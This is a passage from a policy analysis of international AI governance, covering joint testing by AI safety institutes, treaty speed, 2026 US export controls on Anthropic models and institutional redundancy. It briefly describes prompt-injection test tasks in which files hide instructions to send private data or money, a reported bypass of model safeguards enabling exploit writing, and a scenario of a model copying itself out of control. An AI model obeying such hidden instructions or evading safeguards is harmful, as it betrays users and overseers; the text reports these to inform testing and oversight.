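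A stronger form of coordination is mutual recognition, in which one regulator accepts another's inspection or test in place of its own. Kerry and colleagues say AI safety institutes will need it. It can develop slowly, even between allies. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to work towards accepting each other's inspections of drug factories. The plan stalled until they revised it in 2017, and the American regulator finished approving the authorities of all EU member states only in 2019.

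Computer security is a closer parallel to AI. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, the United States, Germany, Japan and other countries, but not China, accept one another's security certificates for products such as network equipment. The members narrowed the arrangement in 2014, and now have to accept one another's more demanding evaluations only for product types for which they have written a common specification.

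Both cases combine features of the two payoff tables. As in the choice of a standard, regulators gain from coordinating, because accepting each other's work saves money. But a lax tester could attract companies that want an easy pass, so each regulator has to examine the other before trusting it. Without that examination, companies could forum-shop for the weakest tester, which would then set the level of scrutiny for everyone.

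### What the safety institutes learned by testing together

The AI safety institutes have begun to test whether they can reproduce one another's results. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, a report by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives the model's scores on a set of school mathematics problems as 96.4% in the American institute's test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. If each country had a law covering models that its own institute scored above 92%, the law would have covered this model in the United States and Britain but not in Singapore.

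The teams exchanged code and records and traced the gap to how each program picked out the model's final answer and how much text it let the model write. After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

A reading test produced a gap in scores that nobody could fix in this way. The American team measured 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and the British 73.3, mainly because the Americans had worked harder to find prompts that brought out the model's best performance. Friendly institutes need a common rule about how much effort to put into this, but between rivals the gap would be a loophole, since a state that wanted its model to appear harmless could put less work into finding good prompts.

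The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, records that Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also taking part. The United States is not on the list and did not join the same nine participants for the third exercise.

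The third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cyberattacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore's strand used 158 tasks. In some, a user asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent passed these tasks if it ignored or refused the hidden instruction and still did the original job.

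The institutes translated the English tasks into eight other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and speakers of each checked the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. The institutes used two AI models to grade the answers, up from one in the second exercise, and human reviewers also graded each answer to measure how often the models were wrong. The institutes gained from working together, because few institutes could assess an agent's behaviour in nine languages on their own.

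But the purpose was to improve methods, and Seah and colleagues say the results were not the main focus. They also identify the tested systems only as Models A and B. That makes sense in a scientific exercise among volunteers, but no government could use the results to restrict a named product.

The network, now called NAAIMES, turned some of these lessons into its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains how outside evaluators should choose existing tests, bring out a model's abilities, keep records and find errors. It doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, measurements of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. These omissions include most of what a government would need to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release.

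UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members plan to address AI agents next. It also summarises a Canadian argument that evaluators should share as much as possible but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons. That is sensible, but it means institutes will find it hardest to check one another's work on the most dangerous abilities.

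The guidance also shows that the United States gets the larger payoff, the 3, while the other members get the 2. It builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute. NIST (2026) reports that the consensus at the network's December 2025 meeting reflected many of the institute's efforts, and promises that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The other members lose little by accepting an American starting point, since they mostly want a common method. China would probably be less willing to accept one.

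### Ozone, climate and the pull of trade law

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is an example of a harmful link between two regimes. It required countries to phase out CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers switched largely to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues cite this as a drawback of fragmentation, because the ozone treaty encouraged the use of a substance that climate negotiators wanted to limit. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol listed HFCs among the gases that rich countries had to cut.

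Governments resolved the conflict in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which commits parties to the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs by more than 80% over about three decades. The first formal proposals for such an amendment came seven years earlier, in 2009. Governments kept the two regimes separate and gave this one climate problem to the ozone treaty, which already had experts on refrigerants and a fund to help poorer countries. Johnson and Urpelainen's theory would instead predict pressure to merge the regimes.

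The case supports arguments for both centralised and polycentric designs. For almost thirty years, no institution had the authority to tell the ozone regime to stop promoting HFCs. But fixing the problem didn't require a central environmental agency. The damage was also smaller than it looks, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases too, so phasing them out slowed global warming.

Bodies that govern AI could easily create a similar conflict. A privacy regulator might tell companies to delete users' conversations after 30 days, while an incident team needs those conversations to trace a cyberattack planned two months earlier. Each body would be doing well by its own measure, so neither would be likely to discover the problem by checking its own performance.

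The governance of world trade became more centralised. After the Second World War, governments planned an International Trade Organization, but the US Congress never approved it. They instead used the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which was meant to be temporary but lasted nearly half a century. In the 1970s they added separate codes on subjects such as subsidies and technical standards, and each country could choose which to sign. The World Trade Organization replaced this patchwork in 1995. Its members had to accept almost all the agreements as a package, along with a common system for settling disputes.

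The separate trade agreements merged into the World Trade Organization partly under pressure. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the old GATT when they joined the new organisation, so a country that stayed behind would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. The merger built on decades of shared rules and habits, but it also relied on this threat, which only economies with very large markets could make.

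After its creation, the WTO affected negotiations outside its own field, as when negotiators kept trade measures out of environmental treaties. Cihon and colleagues present this as a sign of a central body's power, though from an environmental perspective it looks more like a drawback. The evidence is also weaker than the claim suggests, since they cite only one study and no WTO panel has ever struck down a trade measure that an environmental treaty required. If the effect is real, it comes from negotiators leaving such measures out as a precaution.

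Trade rules could influence AI governance in the same way. The trade agreement that the United States, Mexico and Canada signed in 2018 forbids them to demand a program's source code as a condition of import or sale, although regulators may request it for a specific investigation. A negotiator drafting rules for routine inspections of AI models would have to consider whether that exception covers them.

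### Are they governing the same thing?

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, reject the underlying assumption that governments are trying to align their rules on the same subject. They argue that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to improve, and China as part of the infrastructure of a stable society. On this view, the three use "AI safety" to mean different things, and technical adjustments cannot bring their rules into line.

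A software analysis of official texts published between 2023 and 2025 identified words that tend to occur within 15 words of one another. "Safety" was most closely associated with "health" in the EU's texts and with "robustness" in the American texts. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability".

The differences are plausible, but the word counts support them only weakly. A word that occurs once in a text falls into 15 overlapping 15-word windows. In Guo and Zhang's figures, "robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows of the American texts, 14 of them shared with "safety". That suggests the word occurs only once, so the main finding about American safety would rest on a single sentence. The European result partly reflects a stock phrase in the AI Act, "health, safety and fundamental rights". The American texts include President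 Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Guo and Zhang also warn that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) instead separates commercial AGI, which companies sell and regulators can examine, from systems that states build in secret for military and intelligence purposes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Cooperation on technical standards can continue for commercial AGI even while governments race to build the secret systems. This distinction fits the two payoff tables well, but it is not very reassuring, because the worst dangers probably come from the race. A commercial model can also be the basis for a military one.

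Later events have also weakened Max's main precedent, the energy trade between the EU and Russia. That trade continued for years after their political relations broke down in 2014, but the EU cut its imports of Russian gas by well over half after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Practical cooperation can survive years of rivalry and still collapse when the rivalry becomes severe enough.

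The best reply to Guo and Zhang is that governments can coordinate without agreeing on what AI is, as long as they agree on something specific enough to measure. A European lawyer and a Chinese official may mean different things by "safety" and still count the same number of chips in a data centre, or get the same result when they test whether a model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent. The American and British institutes work under very different policies, but their mathematics scores came within two points of each other.

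Separate bodies can agree on definitions for chips, computing power and a few dangerous abilities, but not for broad categories such as "high-risk AI", where the definition depends on what a society wants to protect. A central authority would face the same difficulty, since its members would have to agree on a definition before it could enforce one.

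## Speed in making and changing rules

Cihon and colleagues list slowness as a disadvantage of centralised designs, but slowness can refer to founding an institution, changing its rules, or reacting to an incident. An institution that takes years to found can later change its rules in months, so one design need not be the fastest at all three.

### Founding an institution

Tariff talks are the usual evidence that central rules take longer to agree as more countries join. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took more than eleven times as long as the 1947 round and cut tariffs by 38%, compared with 26% in 1947. But it also produced rules on services and patents and created the WTO. Other negotiations fit the pattern poorly. The table measures the length of each negotiation from the first formal proposal or mandate, except for the treaty on nuclear accidents, which it measures from the Chernobyl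 disaster.

| Agreement | Governments involved | Time to an agreed text | Further time to legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff round, 1947 | 19 | 8 months | 2 months, provisionally |
| IAEA statute, 1956 | 81 | 34 months | 9 months |
| Treaty on reporting nuclear accidents, 1986 | About 110 | 5 months | 1 month |
| Uruguay Round, 1994 | 125 | 91 months | 8 months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | About 160 | 32 months | 86 months |
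| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | About 190 | 41 months, without its annex | Depends on the annex |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2025 | 193 | 11 months | No ratification needed |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | 29 | 12 months | Probably not yet in force |

The members of the IAEA agreed on the nuclear accident treaty in 5 months, while a similar number of governments took 91 months to agree on trade. The accident treaty requires governments to warn others promptly if radiation may cross a border. Giving a warning is easy, and every government wants its neighbours to do it, whereas tariff cuts threaten some industry in every country. The accident treaty's negotiators could also use the IAEA's staff and the reporting guidelines it had published the year before. So an existing central body can speed up a new agreement, at least just after a disaster.

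Kyoto was slow mainly at the second stage, between its adoption in December 1997 and its entry into force in February 2005. Cihon and colleagues put this stage at eight years, but it was closer to seven. The protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialised countries to cover 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not reach that share without Russia, which ratified only in late 2004. WAICO, by contrast, needs three ratifications, which can come from any of its signatories.

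Members of the World Health Organization began work on the Pandemic Agreement in December 2021 and adopted it in May 2025. They left the hardest issue, how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and what vaccines they get in return, to an annex, and gave themselves another year to write it. The agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Although Covid-19 had given these governments as strong a reason to hurry as they are likely to get, the first signatures would have come almost four and a half years after work began even if the annex had been finished on time.

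An institution's opening date can also make it look faster than it was. The IAEA opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, but its board did not approve the standard agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material until 1971. A central AI inspectorate could likewise open long before it was able to carry out inspections.

Cihon and colleagues expect central regimes for a new technology to move slowly if a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or if governments know much less than industry. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. The AI bodies founded since 2024 avoided this delay by requiring only small commitments. The size of the commitments seems to affect speed more than the number of states does, since the UN panel involved every UN member and still took less than a year to create.

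Even a year is a long time in AI development. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this "time horizon", measured largely on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10) and about a thousandfold in three (2^10 = 1,024). Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, which three more years of growth at that rate would raise to about 14 years of full-time work. This calculation only extends the reported rate and is not a forecast. Extending it over 91 months, the length of the Uruguay Round, gives tasks of about half a million working years, which is a good reason not to extrapolate the trend very far.

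Delays in ratification affect what belongs in a founding treaty. A list of dangerous abilities or a fixed limit on computing power could be out of date before the first country ratifies the treaty. A duty to report accidents would stay useful much longer, as would a rule about who may change the computing limit.

### Changing the rules

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already lists through a procedure called adjustment:

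1. The secretariat sends the proposal to every member at least six months before a meeting.
2. The meeting tries to reach consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
3. The UN notifies all members, and the change normally takes effect six months later.

National legislatures do not have to ratify adjustments to the Montreal Protocol. The treaty clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* makes them "binding on all Parties", including any that voted against them. United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) shows that members adopted one round of changes on 7 December 1995 and that most of them took effect on 5 August 1996, eight months later. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from several meetings in the 1990s.

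In September 1997, the members of the Montreal Protocol used both the fast and the slow procedure at a single meeting. They moved up the phase-out of the pesticide methyl bromide by adjustment, which took effect for all members in June 1998. They also agreed to require each country to license its trade in ozone-damaging chemicals. Because this was a new kind of duty, it required an amendment and 20 ratifications. The amendment took effect in November 1999, and only for the countries that had ratified it.

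The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that writes global labour standards, is also a central rule-maker, but it has been slow to change its own rules. Cihon and colleagues cite its difficulties in the 1990s in reforming participation and rule-making. In 1997 its members approved an amendment that would let them repeal obsolete labour treaties, but it did not take effect until 2015. A 1986 amendment to abolish the permanent seats that ten major industrial countries hold on the ILO's governing body had still not taken effect in 2025. Such amendments need ratification by two-thirds of the members, including five of those ten countries, so the countries that would lose their permanent seats can block the change by not ratifying it.

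Centralisation can't explain why one of these bodies needed eight months and the other eighteen years, but procedure explains much more. The comparison is a little unfair to the ILO, since moving a deadline is easier than taking away a powerful country's seat. Shipping is a better test because the organisation and the subject stayed the same while the procedure changed. Governments approved six sets of changes to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, but none took effect because too few states formally accepted them. Under the 1974 convention, a change to the technical rules takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members, or members with at least half the world's merchant shipping, object.

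A procedure for adjusting limits requires one agreed text and one meeting with the authority to change it. If five groups of countries each had their own limit on AI training, each group would have to meet to change its limit, and a gap would remain until the slowest had done so. This is a reason to centralise the few numbers that every country must share, but not the rest of AI governance.

If computing needs keep falling threefold a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit on AI training would become too loose by a factor of about two during an eight-month adjustment (3^(8/12) ≈ 2.1). The factor would be about eleven during a 26-month amendment like the one of 1997.

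The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure covers only chemicals already on the list, which is why HFCs needed a full amendment. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let members lower a limit on training but not regulate something new, such as the sale of stolen models. The ozone treaty's members have also always adjusted by consensus, so nobody knows how a powerful country would react to being outvoted. Domestic courts are another obstacle. In 2006 a US appeals court held that the members' later decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide were not law that American courts could enforce. Those decisions were not adjustments, but the court also doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body.

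International bodies can revise soft law without ratification, as the OECD did with its AI Principles in 2024. This speed is useful for shared definitions and test methods. But when a rule sets a limit that some developers would like to break, their behaviour usually changes more slowly than the text.

### A shutdown in June, a secret until December

Two episodes in 2026 show that the US government reacts when a frontier model turns out to be dangerous. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that covered voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later his administration forced two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market worldwide.

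It began when another American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the worry that users could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relays a Politico account that identifies the company as Amazon and describes 24 hours of tense calls between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do much the same, according to Fortune (2026). Just after 5 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary requiring a licence before any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, could use the models. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it switched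 the models off for everyone.

The government took about a day to shut the models down but 18 days to reverse the decision. A second letter on 26 June let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

It could act that fast by interpreting an existing law more broadly instead of waiting for a new one. Mayer Brown, a law firm, calls the step unprecedented. The Commerce Department had long advised that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. An international agency with a carefully limited mandate could not have expanded its powers this way. That limit would help prevent action on a false alarm, but it would be a serious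 drawback in responding to a real threat.

The improvised response then became routine. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reports that the government finished its framework for new models in August but kept it secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, testers in London or Tokyo could begin work only when a model is released to the public, and their reaction would start weeks after Washington's.

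The second episode moved much more slowly, partly by choice. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The news travelled in this order:

1. From the summer, the companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American AI safety institute. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google took part to a lesser extent.
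2. The United States told Britain's cyber agency through classified channels, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports.
3. On 2 December the NSA told the public that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption in current use. Eight technology companies backed its call to upgrade.
4. On 3 December Britain confirmed the discovery, and Germany's cyber agency issued a similar call to strengthen encryption, according to Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026).
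5. On 5 December the two companies confirmed that the findings were theirs. Anthropic (2026) states that they had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and that they are withholding their methods.

VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause.

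Months of silence were defensible in this case because replacement encryption already existed, the companies and both governments saw no immediate threat, and an early announcement would have told attackers where to look. The last week went less well. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on the replacement standards on 30 November, so the NSA's vague warning two days later left even specialists unsure how bad things were. A British official had to explain that the two findings were "not in the same ballpark". A single spokesman might have prevented that confusion.

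No international AI body had a visible part in either episode. The United States served as the centre both times because the companies are American and it already had the legal powers and the code-breakers. Other countries got only what the US government chose to share. The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026), citing Politico, reports that European experts now fear depending on American intelligence for such warnings. This arrangement also works only for American models. The Commerce Department could not act by sending a letter if the next dangerous discovery happened in a Chinese laboratory.

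### Agreeing on the response in advance

The calls of 11 and 12 June fit a prediction from three months earlier. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argued that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens when prevention fails. As a result, it predicted, people in a crisis would have the critical conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others reason. Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, blames incentives. A company that prepares for emergencies bears the cost itself while everyone shares the benefit, and vague plans leave it more room to bargain with regulators.

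Fields older than AI plan their response to incidents in advance. In the United States, each sector of critical infrastructure has a lead agency that brings its operators together. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks by a deadline. The IAEA provides a common scale for rating nuclear incidents, so that people don't have to agree on terms during one.

For AI, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and keep the sensitive parts confidential. Organisations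 with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

A registry might have helped in June. If Anthropic and the Commerce Department had each filed a plan for responding to broken safeguards, someone could have noticed in advance that a ban on foreign users meant a ban on all users. The two could then have prepared a narrower measure, such as limiting access to vetted customers, which is roughly where they ended up two weeks later. The plans would not have settled the main dispute, which was whether this bypass was dangerous enough to act on.

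The design is centralised only in that one office collects the plans, while each participant keeps its own power to decide. Mengesha thinks that transparency may improve coordination substantially even without legal commitments. That is plausible for emergencies in which everyone wants the same vulnerability fixed, but less so where acting on a trigger means falling behind a competitor. The idea is also untested, and AI incidents are harder to sort into scenarios than outbreaks or reactor accidents.

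Extending the registry to rival powers would be even harder, because a collection of everyone's emergency plans would be a target for theft. A smaller version could record only whom each government and developer will call, and within how many hours. The 1986 nuclear accident treaty requires little more than that, and the United States and the Soviet Union both signed it on the day it opened for signature.

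## What happens when an institution fails

An emergency contact list is useful only while the offices on it still work. International institutions fail in at least four ways:

- Loss of support: a member leaves or stops paying, and the staff can no longer do the job.
- Deadlock: the members can't agree on a decision, or one of them blocks it.
- Error: the institution works as designed but gets the answer wrong. A regulator can miss a dangerous AI model or stop a safe one.
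- Survival in name only: the office stays open and the meetings continue, but the institution makes little progress on its task.

Cihon and colleagues argue that a dispersed system is safer, because it would fail outright only if all its parts broke at once. Kerry and colleagues make a similar claim for their network of networks. Whether they are right depends on whether one working part is enough to do the job and whether the parts are likely to break for the same reason.

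### How often international organisations die

States founded 561 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average. About half of them ended within two decades of their founding, so organisations are most at risk in their early years.

Many of these closures were reorganisations. Successors replaced 61 of the 218 organisations that closed, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations, and another 40 merged with other organisations. Only about a fifth of all 561 organisations closed with neither a successor nor a merger.

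Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, find a lower death rate of 26% among 534 organisations. They class an organisation as major if it has many members, strong institutions or a large staff. About 10% of major organisations have died, compared with 33% of minor ones. The 21 major organisations that have died include the League of Nations, whose members thought it had performed badly enough to justify the effort of replacing it, and the International Refugee Organization, which resettled people after the Second World War and closed when its members saw less need for it.

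European regional organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. Technical bodies had low death rates and security bodies had the highest, although the result for security bodies is statistically solid only if replacement by a successor doesn't count as death. Outside shocks are a leading cause of death, according to *What Kills International Organizations*. Of the 47 organisations that existed just before the First World War, 31 survived the war and its aftermath, and these had on average twice as many members as the rest.

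On this record, a global body that sets methods for testing AI has better prospects than a small alliance that limits military AI. But organisations that work well attract members, so their size is partly a result of their success.

Survival is also weak evidence that an institution is useful. In *Life, Death, or Zombie*, Gray (2018) coded 70 international economic organisations year by year from 1948 to 2013. She counted an organisation as dead in any year when the standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. She called it a zombie if it was active but its members traded less with one another than their size, distance and shared history would predict. About 52% of the sample were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

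The trade test is crude, because trade can fall short for reasons that no secretariat controls and an organisation may do good work in another field. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade but became an important peacekeeper. Still, Gray's explanation for the zombies is relevant to AI. She finds that organisations stay alive when they can attract talented staff and when member states do not constantly interfere with that staff's work. An AI agency would have to compete for staff with some of the best-paying companies in the world.

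In a later policy brief, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record to tell a temporary slump from real decline. For AI bodies, this would reveal a collapse but could miss a zombie, which stays active but achieves little. For example, a testing network might publish guidance every year while companies released most of their frontier models without an outside test. The share of frontier models that independent testers examined before release would better show whether the network was working.

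### What extra bodies add

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in government in 1969, when reformers usually treated overlapping agencies as waste. He borrowed a result from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), Landau argued that adding spare parts one at a time makes the risk of failure fall geometrically.

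Suppose one body misses a dangerous AI model 20% of the time. If three such bodies each examine the model, and any of them can raise the alarm, the system fails only if all three miss the danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1%.

Duplication also reveals mistakes. An organisation with the minimum number of parts has nothing to compare its results with, so "error could not be detected", in Landau's words as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). The AI safety institutes found the error in Singapore's mathematics score because two other institutes had run the same test.

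The figure of 0.008 depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that a quarter of each body's 20% risk comes from a cause that hits all three at once, such as a flawed test they all use. This is a common-cause failure. The shared part is then 5% and the separate part 15%, so the chance that all three miss the danger is about

0.05 + 0.15³ ≈ 0.053

That is almost seven times the independent figure. Adding more bodies barely helps, because the risk can't fall below the shared 5%. Halving the shared part, while leaving each body as fallible as before, would cut the total to about 3%. Nuclear engineers faced this problem long ago. In a typical power plant's protection system, a common cause was orders of magnitude more likely than coincidental separate failures to disable all the backup channels.

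People may also check less carefully when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. This effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit of having several bodies. If a single body misses 20% of dangers, three otherwise independent bodies would each have to miss 58% before the three together did no better than the single body.

These examples assume that one working body is enough. Some tasks require every body to succeed, such as keeping the weights of a dangerous model secret when ten states have copies. The claim that every part must break at once is wrong for these tasks, because a single failure is enough. If each state is 95% reliable, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For the whole system to be 95% reliable, each state would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

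A central authority would face the same problem, since it would still need all ten states to comply. It could help by bringing the weakest states up to standard. Reducing the number of states that hold the dangerous technology would also help, whether or not a central authority does it. If only two states held it and each was still 95% reliable, the failure rate would be about 10%.

### Missing a danger and stopping a safe model

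Landau's argument concerns breakdowns, but a regulator can also fail by acting when it shouldn't. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extends Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applies it to NASA before and after the loss of Challenger. A space agency can launch an unsafe shuttle or hold back a safe one, and a structure that prevents the first mistake may encourage the second.

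Suppose that three independent bodies each miss 20% of dangerous AI models and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones. The share of dangerous models released and the share of safe models blocked then depend on how many bodies must object to stop a release.

| Rule for stopping a release | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three can stop it | 0.8% | 27% |
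| Two of three must object | 10% | 3% |
| All three must object | 49% | 0.1% |

So three regulators can be much safer than one or much more dangerous. The last row is close to the current situation for models with public weights. If a developer can publish from any of three countries, a ban works only when all three impose it. Almost half of the dangerous models are then released, more than twice as many as under a single regulator with authority over all three countries. Having several regulators therefore provides a backup only if the others respect an objection by any one of them.

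*Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) gives the same result in general form. It compares a firm in which either of two reviewers can approve a project with one in which both must. If each reviewer approves a given project with probability p, the first firm approves it with probability p(2 − p) and the second with probability p². If each reviewer would approve a bad project 20% of the time, the first firm approves it 36% of the time and the second 4%. But the second firm rejects more good projects, as *The Architecture of Economic Systems* also concludes, so neither arrangement is always better.

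The choice depends on how common the danger is and how bad it would be. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, letting any of three regulators stop a release, rather than relying on one, would block about 88 more safe models for each extra dangerous one it caught. That could still be worthwhile if the danger is a pandemic, since governments can reverse a mistaken stop. The American shutdown of Anthropic's two models in June 2026, justified or not, lasted 18 days. Blocking 88 safe models to stop one that gives bad financial advice would be absurd. Letting any one regulator veto a release therefore makes sense for a short list of extreme dangers. The two-of-three rule blocks fewer safe models and misses fewer dangerous ones than a single regulator, and it suits a wider range of cases.

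Some safety engineers doubt that redundancy deserves so much attention. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) ranks it among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and favours removing the hazard or simplifying the system. For AI, this might mean leaving detailed data on pathogens out of a model's training instead of adding a third institute to test the model. Drawing on aviation, Downer (2009) argues in *When failure is an option* that regulators' calculations about redundancy rest on ambiguities that make their predictions imperfect. The percentages above show how the risks combine, but they have the same weakness, because nobody knows the real error rate of an AI regulator or how far different regulators' errors overlap.

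### A trade court without judges

The World Trade Organization's appeals stage has been deadlocked since 10 December 2019. Its Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. WTO members fill the seats by consensus, so one government can keep them empty. The United States has done this under presidents of both parties. *Institutional innovation in response to backlash* (Pelc, 2024) recounts how the United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member in 2016, under President Obama, and later refused every appointment.

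A government that loses at the first stage of a WTO dispute can now appeal "into the void", to an Appellate Body with no members, which leaves the case unresolved. The United States, which keeps the body empty, did this itself in February 2026 when it appealed a ruling on its clean energy tax credits, according to Kanth (2026) in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. At the same meeting, it blocked a proposal from 130 countries to fill the seats. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* shows how routine these blocks have become.

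The American government would instead blame the Appellate Body, which it says created obligations that members had never accepted and took too long over its decisions. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the US Trade Representative maintained that nobody had addressed its fundamental concerns. On this view, the court had already failed through error, and the blockade was the only remedy left. Even so, letting one member disable the whole court is a poor way to correct its mistakes, because the sound rulings stop along with the bad ones.

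In 2020 a group led by the EU set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It uses an obscure clause in the WTO's rules that allows two governments to settle a dispute by arbitration. Its members promise in advance to use this procedure for their appeals, and the results are binding without a vote by the wider WTO membership. The founders also added word limits and tighter deadlines, which answered some of the American criticisms.

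By September 2026 the arrangement covered 60.4% of world trade and 62 WTO members, including China, Japan and Britain (The Brussels Times, *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*, 2026). Members' ministers still call it temporary, and in a joint statement published by Global Affairs Canada (2026) they gave priority to repairing the WTO's own system.

The substitute had decided only one case when Pelc studied it, so he looked for effects on behaviour instead. He compared how countries treated different trading partners over time and found that members imposed fewer harmful trade measures on one another, and that the effect was growing. This is encouraging, though governments that join may already be more inclined to treat one another well. Pelc also found that countries joined mainly when they had many foreign barriers to challenge. By the same measure, the United States had little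 to gain from stronger enforcement.

A backup for an AI authority might attract a similar membership. Countries without frontier developers would have good reason to join, but the countries that host those developers might stay out, leaving few frontier developers for the backup to inspect. The trade substitute also worked because its members could use it without American help. Pelc contrasts it with INSTEX, a European payment channel for trade with Iran that failed largely because banks feared provoking the United States. AI is closer to the INSTEX case because the United States could restrict access to chips and models for anyone who used an AI body it opposed.

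The MPIA supports the case for central rules that include a backup procedure. After the appeals court broke down, the common rulebook and the unused clause allowed some members to rebuild much of it within months. An AI treaty could deliberately include such a clause, so that willing members could keep inspecting one another if one government blocked the inspectorate.

### The health agency without its largest funder

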